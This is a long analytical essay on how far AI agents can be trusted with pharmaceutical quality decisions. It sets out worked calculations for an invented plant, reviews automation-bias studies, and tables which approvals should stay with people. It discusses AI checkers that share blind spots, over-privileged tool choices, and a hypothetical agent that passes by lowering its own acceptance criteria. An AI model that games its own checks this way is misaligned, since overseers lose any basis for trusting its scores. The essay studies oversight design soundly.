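The last safeguard is a record from which someone can reconstruct the decision. An audit trail shows, for example, that the agent changed the class to "minor" at 14:32. Drapeau also wants a record of the information and steps that led to the decision, which he calls "decision provenance", a term from a 2018 proposal by Singh, Cobbe and Norval. The plant's complete log of each live run would supply most of this, provided that it includes the full ranked list from each search and not just the five cases the agent chose. An investigator could then tell whether the agent rejected the decisive record or the search failed to return it.

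EY argues that autonomous agents are a regulatory problem only when their actions can't be traced. This understates the difficulty. Records help people find and correct errors only after someone has a reason to look, so a bad batch can still reach the market even if the agent's misclassification is perfectly documented.

### Can the plant undo an error, and would anyone notice it?

These safeguards will let some errors through, and the consequences depend mostly on whether the plant can undo the action before affected product moves on (reversibility) and whether later checks would reveal the errors (detectability). Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action itself, so a manager's approval does not make an irreversible action easier to undo. They don't rate detectability separately in their levels of agency, although their email example depends on it.

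Closing a CAPA by mistake can do more harm than opening one needlessly, although the two look like similar changes in a database. A needless CAPA normally wastes only time, because colleagues can cancel it and quality assurance approves corrective actions before anyone implements them. Closing a CAPA ends the work, so if the agent closes the dryer's CAPA after a technician has replaced a seal that was not the cause, nobody has a reason to look again until the dryer overheats. The plant can then reopen the CAPA in seconds, but it may already have shipped several batches.

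A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this affects the evidence the plant needs. Suppose the agent handles 200 CAPAs a year, and people catch 95% of wrong openings in time but only 20% of wrong closures.

| | Opening | Closing |
|---|---|---|
| Errors a year at a 5% error rate | 10 | 10 |
| Errors that nobody catches in time | 0.5 | 8 |
| Error rate at which 0.5 a year get through | 5% | 0.31% |
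| Cases without an error needed to show that rate with 95% confidence | 59 | 958 |
| Time to collect them | 3.5 months | 4.8 years |

The plant therefore needs about 16 times as much evidence before it lets the agent close CAPAs. Even that is too little, because the table treats a needless CAPA and an unsolved fault as equally harmful. The result depends heavily on the catch rates, so the plant would have to measure them, for instance by putting deliberate errors into a test system.

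Classifying a deviation as minor is more like closing a CAPA than opening one. Anyone with permission can change the class later, but people are less likely to check a deviation once it is labeled minor. The plant could make misclassifications easier to notice by showing batch reviewers every deviation the agent classified as minor. It could also make the decision easier to reverse by keeping the affected batch in quarantine until a reviewer has seen that list.

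### A second AI as checker

Another AI system could check the agent's work on all 1,500 deviations without adding to anyone's workload, but the plant would need to know how well the checker catches the agent's mistakes, which its overall accuracy doesn't show. Suppose the agent and the checker each miss 10% of critical deviations overall. If their errors were independent, both would miss only 1%, or 0.3 a year. But if the checker misses 60% of the cases that the agent has already missed, both miss 6%, or 1.8 a year.

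An agent and its checker are more likely to make the same mistakes if they share a model, search tools or data. A checker that receives only the agent's summary is especially weak because it can't find facts the summary omits. The plant could choose a model from another developer, give it the original record and have it run its own search, but the two models may still have learned from much of the same public text. Yang and colleagues used models from two developers, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, to check whether every tool in their benchmark could complete its task. Two people then audited the scenarios that passed, and a third helped settle disagreements. A short program that compares expiry dates with dates of use may be more independent than either model, though it can check only those dates.

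Drapeau also raises the problem of segregation of duties, the practice of having different people carry out and approve work. One agent may select the evidence, interpret it, recommend a class and route the record, combining roles that a factory normally separates. Dividing the work among several agents doesn't restore the separation if they share a model. Safin and Balta also warn that errors by a subordinate agent are harder to attribute than those in a direct human decision. A checker is most useful for flagging cases where its result differs from the agent's, which then go to a person. A matching result should not count as the quality unit's approval.

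### Models that the plant does not control

A plant that uses a hosted model sends its records to a supplier's servers, where the supplier can change how the model works. A model can therefore behave differently under the same name. DeepSeek-v3.2 made over-privileged choices in 31.8% of tasks in the original ToolPrivBench study and in 18.6% when Parkinson and colleagues repeated it. They call the comparison only indicative because tool order, settings and the way providers ran the models differed. In their own tests, adding an irrelevant note on response times to each tool's description raised DeepSeek's rate from 18.6% to 30.7%. The plant should therefore control changes to tool descriptions and settings as strictly as changes to the model.

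According to GMP Publishing, the proposed revision of Annex 11, the EU guideline on computerised systems, strengthens requirements for supplier oversight, audit trails and security. For veterinary medicines, binding EU rules have covered outsourced activities and computerised systems since 16 July 2026, as Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers* explains. Neither account describes terms specific to AI suppliers, so the plant would have to negotiate its own. It would need at least these rights:

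- A fixed, identified version of the model, and written notice before the supplier changes it, its filters or the way it runs.
- Continued access to the old version for long enough to retest the agent on the new one.
- Prompt notice of security breaches and known faults.
- Logs for as long as the plant must keep the related batch records, in a form that people can read after the supplier retires the model.
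- A ban on training with the plant's records, which would also keep its test cases secret.
- Audits of the supplier and its subcontractors, and help in answering inspectors' questions.

A large AI company may refuse to let a customer audit it if that customer sends only six deviations a day. The plant could instead accept an independent auditor's report, buy through a specialist supplier that agrees to these terms, or run an open model on its own servers. If it stays with a hosted model, it could submit the same 60 old records every morning and compare the answers. If a hidden change altered the answers to 5% of such records, the plant would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one difference (1 − 0.95^60). It would first need to know how often the answers vary when nothing has changed.

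## How much protection does human approval add?

FDA's drug centre wants a person to approve each classification before it takes effect, whatever limits the plant builds around its agent. The protection this adds depends on how many of the agent's mistakes that person notices. The plant can measure this, much as makers of injectable medicines measure how many defects their inspectors notice.

Suppose the agent misses 5% of critical deviations, and a reviewer reads every report before approving it. Today's process, an investigator followed by a quality reviewer, misses 3%. (These figures are invented. The 3% is lower than the 10% in earlier examples because it counts only deviations that get past both people.)

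| Share of the agent's misses that the reviewer catches | Critical deviations that both miss | Number a year, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 0.3 |
| 40% | 3% | 0.9 |
| 30% | 3.5% | 1.05 |

The break-even point is 40%, so the plant does better than today with the 80% reviewer and worse with the 30% reviewer, although a qualified person has signed every record in both cases.

As with an AI checker, a human reviewer's overall accuracy doesn't measure what share of the agent's errors the reviewer catches, because a reviewer who starts from the agent's report is likely to make some of the same errors.

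Reviewers can also introduce errors. If the reviewer who catches 80% of the agent's errors also wrongly lowers the class of 3% of the critical deviations that the agent got right, this adds 2.85 percentage points (0.95 × 3%) to the share of critical deviations classed too low. That brings the share to 3.85%, which is above today's rate. The plant could reduce this risk by requiring a second person to agree before anyone lowers a class.

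### Less testing in exchange for a reviewer

Under two clauses of the draft European annex (the PIC/S draft), a company has to control the reviewer's work. Clause 3.3 applies where a human operator makes the decision and the company has tested the model less. The company must describe the operator's responsibility as part of the model's intended use, and monitor the operator's training and consistency "like any other manual process". Clause 10.5 adds that the company should keep records of the review, and that the review may have to cover every output.

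Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant writing in Pharmaceutical Online, says a company may test the model less if it documents and monitors the human reviewer's role in the process. In his experience, monitoring the reviewer is harder than testing the model, because teams are used to testing software but have seldom had to prove that someone's reviews are consistent.

Neither clause specifies how many errors the reviewer has to catch. The comparison with manual processes suggests that a plant could qualify its reviewers on agent reports with known errors, as companies qualify inspectors on test kits. Otherwise, the plant would be replacing test results with an assumption that its reviewers catch enough errors.

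Mondaq's *The Difference Between An AI Control And A Description Of One* similarly argues that a policy promising "human review" doesn't specify what the reviewer sees, how much time they have, or whether they can reject an output without penalty. A signature at the invented plant would prove that somebody opened the report, but it would be weak evidence that anybody checked it.

### Approvers who saw nothing wrong

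Bhandari also describes a case much like the invented plant's. A European medicines company had built an AI tool that read the description of a deviation, asked the person reporting it a few questions, and proposed a risk class and the content of a CAPA. The quality team approved every classification, and each one looked reasonable.

During a periodic review, Bhandari and the company compared the tool's risk classes by site and found that it had rated every deviation at one site medium or low. The tool had been trained on a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The tool searched for words from its training, such as "sterile", and gave a low or medium score when it didn't find them. Some of those deviations should have been high risk. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it hasn't been trained on.

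Bhandari doesn't report how many deviations were misclassified or whether any product was affected, and the company is anonymous. But the mechanism is easy to believe. "Medium" is a common class, so a reviewer who sees one medium packaging deviation has no reason to object. The absence of any high ones was suspicious, but a reviewer could notice it only by looking at many reports together.

Approval can also hide such an error from later tests, because the approved class enters the database as a human decision. Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given* describes an experiment where crowdworkers labelled material with and without an AI's suggestions. The suggestions made their choices more like the model's, and the model then scored better when researchers tested it against the answers people had approved. If the plant tests the next version of its agent on classes that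 reviewers approved, it will probably overrate that version for the same reason.

### What people catch when the AI is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. Reviewers at the invented plant might accept a rating of "minor" for a critical event, which would be an error of commission, or never ask about a past dryer fault that the agent left out, which would be an error of omission.

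*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to checking batch records. The researchers asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and included errors of known types. Participants corrected 82% of errors such as a confused digit, and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong row or column. They corrected only 31% of the errors that they had to apply the on-screen definitions to recognize.

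These rates are close to the invented reviewers' 80% and 30%. A wrong deviation class is more like a broken definition than a wrong digit, so a reviewer might be good at catching a miscopied batch number but poor at catching a critical deviation labelled "minor". However, the crowdworkers were not trained quality staff, earned about £2 for the task, and had no stake in the result.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw an answer from an AI agent called CORA and the sources it cited, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

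The result was much worse where CORA was wrong. In 48 of these decisions, the physician had started with the right answer. Physicians who saw no support for the wrong answer in CORA's sources kept their correct one in 23 of 25 cases. When a source seemed to support the wrong answer, they gave up their correct one in 15 of 23 cases. The published counts also imply 44 decisions in which the physician and CORA were both wrong at the start, and none of these ended correctly. The final answer was right in only 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong (about 34%), compared with 48 before the physicians saw its advice. A reviewer who caught errors at that rate would fall short of the invented plant's 40%.

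The numbers are small, and questions where a wrong answer looks well supported may just be harder. Still, the dryer fault report, which correctly cites five harmless precedents, is the kind that would mislead a careful reader.

People trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT. Those whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, according to its preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

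An older, much-cited experiment found a larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, a task somewhat like choosing between minor, major and critical. When a supposed AI suggested the wrong category, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

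Other studies found less automation bias, or the opposite bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that the evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, and that four such studies found none. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), both people at the US military academy at West Point and members of the general public rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Quality staff who look for faults in documents every day may also be sceptical reviewers, but nobody seems to have published a test of this.

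### Errors that almost never come

In most of these experiments the AI was wrong far more often than a useful agent would be.

| Setting | How often the AI was wrong |
|---|---|
| Emissions tables that Beck and colleagues scored | 4 in 7 |
| Last 40 mammograms in Dratsch's experiment | 3 in 10 |
| Decisions with CORA | 1 in 8 |
| Critical deviations missed at the invented plant, per report reviewed | 1 in 1,000 |

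At a 5% miss rate, the agent misses 1.5 critical deviations a year, so the reviewer encounters one about every eight months. The agent will make less serious mistakes more often, which may help keep reviewers attentive.

Research on vigilance suggests that people are bad at watching for rare problems. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), older studies found that observers detect fewer signals as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer, and that operators check an automated system less as it fails less often. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the underlying problem by 1983. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises her argument that automating routine work leaves people to watch for the unexpected while they lose the skill to deal with it.

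*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment with people who supervised AI agents on tasks that included writing code. Participants were more likely to notice a hidden defect right after the agent visibly failed, but the effect faded if the agent did one task correctly in between. At the invented plant, there would be hundreds of correct reports between one missed critical deviation and the next.

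A trial in lung pathology came closer to realistic conditions. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. Pathologists were more accurate with the AI than without it. But even in a trial this large, they had only 120 chances to catch a mistake, and the AI was still wrong more than 20 times as often as the deviation agent misses a critical case.

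### Do people and AI do better together?

Studies of people working with AI give some reason to think that a reviewer who catches few errors can do harm.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (Hedges' g). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outperform about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever of the two was better alone. On the same assumption, the average combination would outperform only about 36% of the better party's unaided results.

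AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for this analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each of three stages. Results also varied greatly between experiments. The pattern does match an earlier, conventional analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which found a g of −0.23 across 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the loss occurred in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains, and that the studies from 2022–23 alone showed no overall effect.

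The benefit of human approval seems to depend most on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in the 2024 analysis, people and AI together outperformed either alone where people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better (g = −0.54). One possible reason is that people underrate good advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists in which the AI outperformed 78% of them on a common measure of accuracy, but its help did not improve their performance on average because they gave its advice too little weight.

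For the invented plant, this means a reviewer is most likely to help while the agent is worse than the staff. Once the agent is better, the reviewer may lower average accuracy. The plant might accept that, because a needless "major" and a missed critical deviation have the same weight in the average, and a reviewer who rates too many deviations as too serious may still catch the dangerous ones. The plant could check whether a reviewer helps by testing staff alone, the agent alone, and the agent with a reviewer on the same cases.

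### What a person adds besides a second look

A human reviewer knows things that are never entered in the database. Someone who has worked at the plant for ten years remembers that the dryer used to be called a fluid bed, and may have heard that morning that a technician was having trouble with it. This knowledge makes the reviewer less likely to make the same errors as the agent, which is what the plant needs from a second check.

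People also catch errors when they have knowledge and time. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial in which general cardiologists judged that 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical AI, contained clinically significant fabrications. Cardiologists overseeing the system identified most of these, and the combination made fewer errors overall. This is probably the best recent evidence for expert review, though reviewers have plenty of reason to stay alert when 6.5% of responses contain such fabrications.

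A person can also refuse to approve a record. An investigator who thinks the report is based on the wrong dryer can stop the record and call the production floor, whereas the agent stops only under conditions that somebody foresaw. The power to refuse adds little protection if it is difficult to use. Mondaq's *Governing AI That Acts, Part 2* observes that when a system is right 99.7% of the time, doubting any one output can feel irrational, and colleagues may see the doubter as holding things up.

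Human approval also makes someone responsible for the decision. In batch release and deviation management, the AI commonly recommends and a person decides, according to *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues, 2025). In an interview for O'Connell's *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape*, the consultant Brice Dreamer says that whoever signs a report will always be responsible for it. A named signatory gives inspectors someone to question and the company someone with a reason to object to a bad system.

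However, responsibility may not make people notice more errors. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a bonus for finishing among the most accurate tenth, and it made no meaningful difference. But the bonus was only 75 pence, a weaker incentive than a professional's reputation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability. Even so, a plant that keeps a signatory for accountability should not also count that person as a safeguard until it has measured what share of errors they catch.

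### Ways to strengthen review

**Judging before seeing the agent's answer.** The reviewer reads the original record and chooses a class before seeing the agent's choice. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. It takes the most work, because the reviewer repeats the whole classification, and it leaves at least one gap, because the reviewer and the agent can make the same mistake. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a pathology study in which an AI's advice happened to match a pathologist's own wrong estimate and so reinforced it. At the plant, agreement between reviewer and agent would be weak evidence that the class is correct if both had worked from the same incomplete list of past cases.

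It is also unclear how much it matters whether the person or the AI gives an opinion first. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which doctors used an AI as either a first or a second opinion. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), both arrangements led to better diagnoses than conventional resources did, but doctors working with the AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites an analysis of 52 healthcare studies in which clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those in a sequential hand-off. The plant could reserve independent judgement for events involving materials or sterile products, where a miss would do the most harm.

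**Planted errors.** The plant could add two altered reports a month to the reviewer's queue, each with a critical deviation that the agent appears to have classified as minor. The reviewer would know that some reports are altered but not which ones. Errors of this kind would then appear in about one report in 60 instead of one in 1,000. The software would have to show the altered reports from a separate test system and intercept any approval of them.

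Planted errors also provide the measurement that clause 3.3 implies. If reviewers catch 19 of 24 in a year, their catch rate is probably between 58% and 93% (a 95% confidence interval), above the 40% the plant needs. Review at that rate can replace some testing of the agent. After 59 critical cases without a miss, the plant can be fairly confident that the agent misses no more than 5%. If reviewers catch at least 58% of those misses, no more than about 2.1% of critical cases get past both. Showing that the agent alone misses no more than 3% would take 99 cases without a miss, and the 40 more cases would take well over a year to occur. The calculation works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the agent's own, so the plant should model them on real misses, including reports that cite five sound precedents and omit the sixth.

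**Time and effort.** At 20 minutes a report, review takes two hours a day, or 500 hours a year. If the plant doesn't set those hours aside, reviewers will fit the reports in between other duties, and participants in *Looks Fine to Me* checked less when time was short. The evidence that more time improves review is mixed. Beck and colleagues found that slower participants caught more errors only when the analysis adjusted for other differences between people, and time pressure weakened the false agreement in the pathology study.

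The effort of disagreeing may matter more. When Beck and colleagues required participants who rejected the AI's figure to supply the right one, participants rejected fewer wrong figures. They also rejected fewer correct ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Many quality systems would let a reviewer accept a class with one click but require a written justification for changing it. The plant could instead ask for a one-sentence reason for either decision.

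Showing reviewers more of the agent's work may help them judge it. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared physicians' judgments of an AI that showed its use of tools with their judgments of one that showed only its reasoning. Physicians less often trusted the tool-using system too much or too little, though the two systems may have differed in other ways. A deviation reviewer who saw that the agent had searched only for "dryer" could try another word. Written explanations are less dependable because, according to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance unless the output is easy to check.

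**Trend review** is the method that worked in Bhandari's case. Suppose packaging accounts for 300 of the invented plant's deviations a year, and 8% of them are normally major or critical. A run of 36 packaging deviations with none above minor would happen by chance less than 5% of the time (0.92^36), and the plant would have that many in about six weeks. If it counted only critical deviations, at 2%, it would need 149, which would take six months. Trend review finds errors that the agent repeats, often after the batches have left the plant, so it would not have found the one misclassified dryer fault.

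The plant can also monitor trends in its reviewers' work. Dreamer advises site leaders to look closely when corrections drop to zero or review times suddenly shrink. Either change could mean that the agent has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking. Testing whether reviewers catch deliberately inserted errors would show which.

If the plant can adopt only two of these measures, planted errors and trend review seem the best pair. They reveal different kinds of failure, and both produce numbers that an inspector can examine.

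### Should review shrink as the agent improves?

The National Law Review article suggests less review for more reliable tools, and cost is a strong argument for this. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an employee of the software company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent.

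The argument is sound in principle. If the agent at the hypothetical plant missed only 2.5% of critical deviations, it would beat the current 3% miss rate without any reviewer. But the plant would need 119 critical cases without a miss to show this with 95% confidence, which would take about four years to accumulate. And reliability validated in one place may not hold in another, as happened at the packaging site.

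The argument also assumes that reviewers stay as good as they were. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI read CVs less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. Suppose the same happens at the plant:

| Agent misses | Reviewer catches | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 1% |
| 2.5% | 80% | 0.5% |
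| 2.5% | 30% | 1.75% |

The agent has become twice as reliable, but more critical deviations get through than with the old agent and an alert reviewer. The plant would still do better than today's 3%, but a report on the agent's accuracy alone would not show this increase in deviations.

How the plant cuts review therefore matters. With 100 hours a year instead of 500, it could spend four minutes on every report or 20 minutes on a fifth of them. Four minutes is barely enough time to open the temperature trace. Thoroughly reviewing a random fifth would maintain the reviewer's skill but catch only 16% of the agent's misses (0.2 × 80%), so the plant has to choose the reports that most need review. Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the study of 227 radiologists, proposes letting the AI read the cases it is confident about and giving clinicians the rest. That would save much of the work but, like the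 agent's confidence threshold, would probably miss the dryer fault.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to how much review an agent needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

FDA requires a person to clear every report, so a plant cannot read only a fifth of them. But one under pressure to save time could comply by spending four minutes on each.

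## Which quality decisions should a person still approve?

A plant with 500 hours a year for human review should spend them on the decisions where a human approver matters most, which may not be the ones that sound most serious. There are three separate reasons to keep a person in charge, and a better agent would not remove all of them.

A person must still approve some quality decisions because a law or regulation assigns them to people. A better agent can't change that, although its results might persuade lawmakers to, and there is little sign of this yet. In July 2026 the EU turned much of its guidance on making veterinary medicines into directly binding law, and Mondaq lists Qualified Person certification and recalls among the subjects covered. The EU published new legislation for human medicines on 3 December 2026, but it will not apply until December 2028, according to HealthStat.gr's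 *Δημοσιεύτηκε η νέα φαρμακευτική νομοθεσία στην Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek news report. The present directive and its Qualified Person requirement therefore remain in force until then.

One reason for a person to still approve a decision is that nobody has shown that an agent makes it well enough. In some cases a good agent could supply that evidence by passing a good test, but in others the events are too rare for the plant to obtain it. A better agent is more likely to get 299 critical cases right in a row, but the plant still has to find 299 cases to test it on.

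The third reason is accountability, the view that a person should answer for the decision however well the machine performs. Drapeau argues that a person can share work with a model but not a signature. But this reason is easy to overuse, because somebody already answers for everything a factory does without approving each action, including each adjustment by the dryer's control program. Accountability requires a person to decide each case only when no correct answer exists for the company to test the machine against, which happens when a decision trades harm to some patients against harm to others.

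Writers often don't distinguish between judgement and accountability as reasons for human approval. Stassen (2025), in *The European Qualified Person*, holds that AI "cannot currently replace" the Qualified Person's scientific judgement or legal accountability. A better model might one day match the judgement, but only a change in the law could transfer the accountability.

### Decisions with a strong case for a person

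All three reasons apply to batch disposition. At two tablets a day, the invented plant's batch of two million is a month's supply for about 33,000 people, who can't tell whether the tablets are sound. A recall would come too late for anyone who had already taken them. Evidence would also be very slow to collect. If the plant makes 500 batches a year and five of them are unfit for release, it would take 60 years to see 299 unfit ones. Drapeau adds that an operator may understand exactly why a batch should be rejected and still have no authority to reject it. Under GMP, competence alone has never been enough to give someone authority, so a more competent agent would not automatically gain it.

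An error in a specification or a master production record can do more damage than a wrong release, because it affects every later batch. Suppose a plant makes 40 batches of a tablet a year, and an agent wrongly widens the limit for how slowly the tablets may dissolve. If nobody notices for nine months, the plant will have made 30 batches to the wrong limit. Later checks won't reveal the mistake, because they compare the tablets with the incorrect specification. Staff can restore the old text in minutes, but that doesn't bring back tablets already sold.

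US regulations assign these approvals to the quality unit, so a person would still have to give them even if agents improved. An agent could still do much of the drafting. In its letter to Purolea, FDA accepted that a firm may use AI "as an aid in document creation" but objected to the lack of review.

A test result is out of specification when it falls outside the product's limits. The cause may be a bad batch or a laboratory mistake, such as a wrongly diluted sample. If staff can show that it was a mistake, they invalidate the result and test again. But someone could find an excuse for every failure and repeat the test until the batch passes. Suppose a batch is so weak that it passes any one test only 20% of the time. An agent that invalidated every failure and ordered up to three more tests would give the batch a 59% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.8⁴).

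If an agent wrongly blamed a failed test on a laboratory mistake, few people would notice, because the final certificate would show a pass. The laboratory can test retained samples again, but this protects every patient only if it happens before the product is released. A language model is a particular risk here because it can write a convincing account of a laboratory mistake that never happened.

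Better agents could take over some decisions to invalidate a failed test result. The plant could test an agent on a mix of samples that chemists had deliberately diluted wrongly and samples that really were weak. It could also use an ordinary program to stop the agent from invalidating a result unless an instrument log showed the fault, such as a pump that stopped halfway through a run. A person would still make decisions that depend on an analyst's memory of what happened at the bench. Upholding the failed result and starting an investigation needs much less protection.

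Critical deviations should stay with a person mostly because there is too little evidence of how well agents handle them. No regulation explicitly requires a person to choose each deviation's class, although FDA's drug centre currently expects a person to approve it. The plant has only 30 critical deviations a year, too few to test an agent properly, but many plants together could collect enough. Of the decisions reserved for people, this is therefore the one that better agents are most likely to take over.

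People should keep responsibility for closing critical deviations longer than for classifying them, because a wrong closure, like a wrongly closed CAPA, ends the search for the cause. Drapeau also counts closure as an approval, and notes that even a human investigator may recommend a CAPA without the authority to approve its closure.

The plant should decide which deviations go to a person using facts that an ordinary program can read, such as a sterile product, an expired ingredient or a machine with no history. If the plant relied on the agent's own classification, a person would never see an event that the agent wrongly called minor.

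If a company fails to recall a bad batch, patients keep taking it, and if it recalls a sound one, some patients lose a medicine they need and the company can't quickly put the tablets back on pharmacy shelves. Tests on returned stock may show that a recall was needless, but a missed recall may come to light only through complaints. A plant that considers two recalls a year would need about 150 years to collect 299 decisions, and hardly any two would be alike. Even with a perfect forecast of both harms, someone would still have to decide how much risk to accept for one group to protect another. An agent could safely do the urgent preparation, such as tracing which wholesalers received the batch.

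The agent's own limits and acceptance criteria are a special case, because no test could justify letting the agent change them. Suppose the plant requires it to recognise 95% of serious deviations and it recognises 92%. If it can lower the requirement to 90%, it passes. Its score is then no evidence that it should be allowed to change the requirement, and the same is true of any later version, however capable.

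Industry has largely accepted this in its proposals. According to Pharmaceutical Online, the draft European annex makes a process expert responsible for the acceptance criteria before testing begins. ISPE (2025) asked regulators to cut much of the draft's detail but kept the expert in its suggested wording for this clause.

### Decisions an agent could take alone

With most of the other candidates, such as routing, people soon notice errors and can reverse them. If an agent schedules laboratory tests in a poor order, a result arrives late and someone asks why. If it opens ten needless investigations and staff spend two hours on each before cancelling them, the plant loses 20 hours of staff time.

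The evidence for letting an agent act without human approval is best for adjustments inside a validated range, because engineers have tested the range in advance and instruments measure the result. Tablet presses already work this way. An agent could choose the settings while an ordinary program enforced the limits. The plant would need to have validated combinations of settings as well as each setting separately, since a high drying temperature and a long drying time may each be harmless but together spoil the powder.

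An agent can retrieve records without approval, even though retrieval errors can be serious and are hard to notice. A reviewer can't see what is missing from a list, so search tests and complete logs are better safeguards than approval.

The table compares these decisions on their merits, but FDA told Purolea in a letter to have an authorised person from its quality unit clear any output from an AI agent.

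| Decision | Harm from an error | Would anyone notice? | Can the plant undo it? | Reason for a human approver | Would a better agent remove that reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a batch | Patients take bad tablets | Rarely in time | Only partly, by recall | Law, evidence, accountability | No |
| Changing a specification or master record | Every later batch may be wrong | Rarely, because later checks use the same document | The text, but not the batches sold | Law, evidence | No |
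| Declaring an out-of-specification result invalid | A failing batch appears to pass | Rarely | Only before release | Evidence, and the quality unit's duty to review | Partly, where an instrument recorded the mistake |
| Classifying a critical deviation | Nobody looks for the root cause | Sometimes, at batch record review | Until release | Evidence | Yes, with enough shared cases |
| Closing a critical deviation | The fault returns | Often only when it returns | The record, but not the batches sold | Evidence, and the quality unit's authority | Perhaps, but later than for classifying |
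| Deciding on a recall | Patients take bad medicine or lose good medicine | Slowly | Mostly not | Evidence, accountability | No |
| Changing the agent's limits or criteria | All its later decisions may be worse | Rarely, because its scores may rise | The settings, but not their effects | Evidence that no test can supply, accountability | No |
| Retrieving records | Later decisions rest on an incomplete list | Rarely | Yes, until someone acts on it | None, because approval seldom helps | – |
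| Scheduling | Delay | Soon | Yes | None | – |
| Routing | Delay | Usually within a day | Yes | None | – |
| Opening an investigation | Wasted hours | Soon | Yes | None | – |
| Placing a batch on hold | Delay, and possibly a shortage | Soon, if someone is responsible for the hold | Yes, unless the product expires | None for starting it, but a person should end it | – |
| Adjusting a process within its validated range | Wasted tablets, or bad ones if a sensor fails | Usually, by measurement | For later tablets | None, if fixed limits enforce the range | – |

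Human approval in the table's upper rows protects patients less than the table may suggest, because those decisions depend on work in the lower rows. For example, the Qualified Person who certifies a batch relies on a deviation file that an agent may have assembled. Drapeau expects the first major failure of an agent in a quality system to look ordinary, such as a trend that goes unnoticed or a CAPA that is never opened. The final reviewer may even approve the result.

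### Holding a batch before releasing one

An agent can earn permission to place a batch on hold long before it can earn permission to release one. If people keep making the decisions they make now and the agent may only add holds, it can't send a bad batch to patients by itself, and its mistakes only cause delays that a person can end.

A simple calculation shows when a hold is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the batch is bad, R the harm from releasing a bad batch, and H the harm from holding a good one. Holding is better when

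p × R > (1 − p) × H, which means p > H / (H + R)

If a bad release does 100 times as much harm as a needless hold, the agent should hold any batch with more than about a 1% chance of being bad (1/101). If a hold would leave patients without treatment, the ratio might be only 10, which would raise the threshold to about 9% (1/11).

The invented plant makes 500 batches a year. Five are bad, and staff release one of those five. Suppose an agent would catch half of the bad batches that staff miss, but would also hold 4% of the 495 good ones. Every two years, it would stop one bad batch and cause about 40 needless holds. The agent would be worth using at a ratio of 100 but not at a ratio of 10.

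A plant can lose the benefit of having an agent hold suspicious batches if staff begin to treat the absence of a hold as clearance. Reviewers may then check the other batches less carefully, and the agent would influence releases without authorization. The plant should count how many bad batches staff catch on their own before and after the agent starts work.

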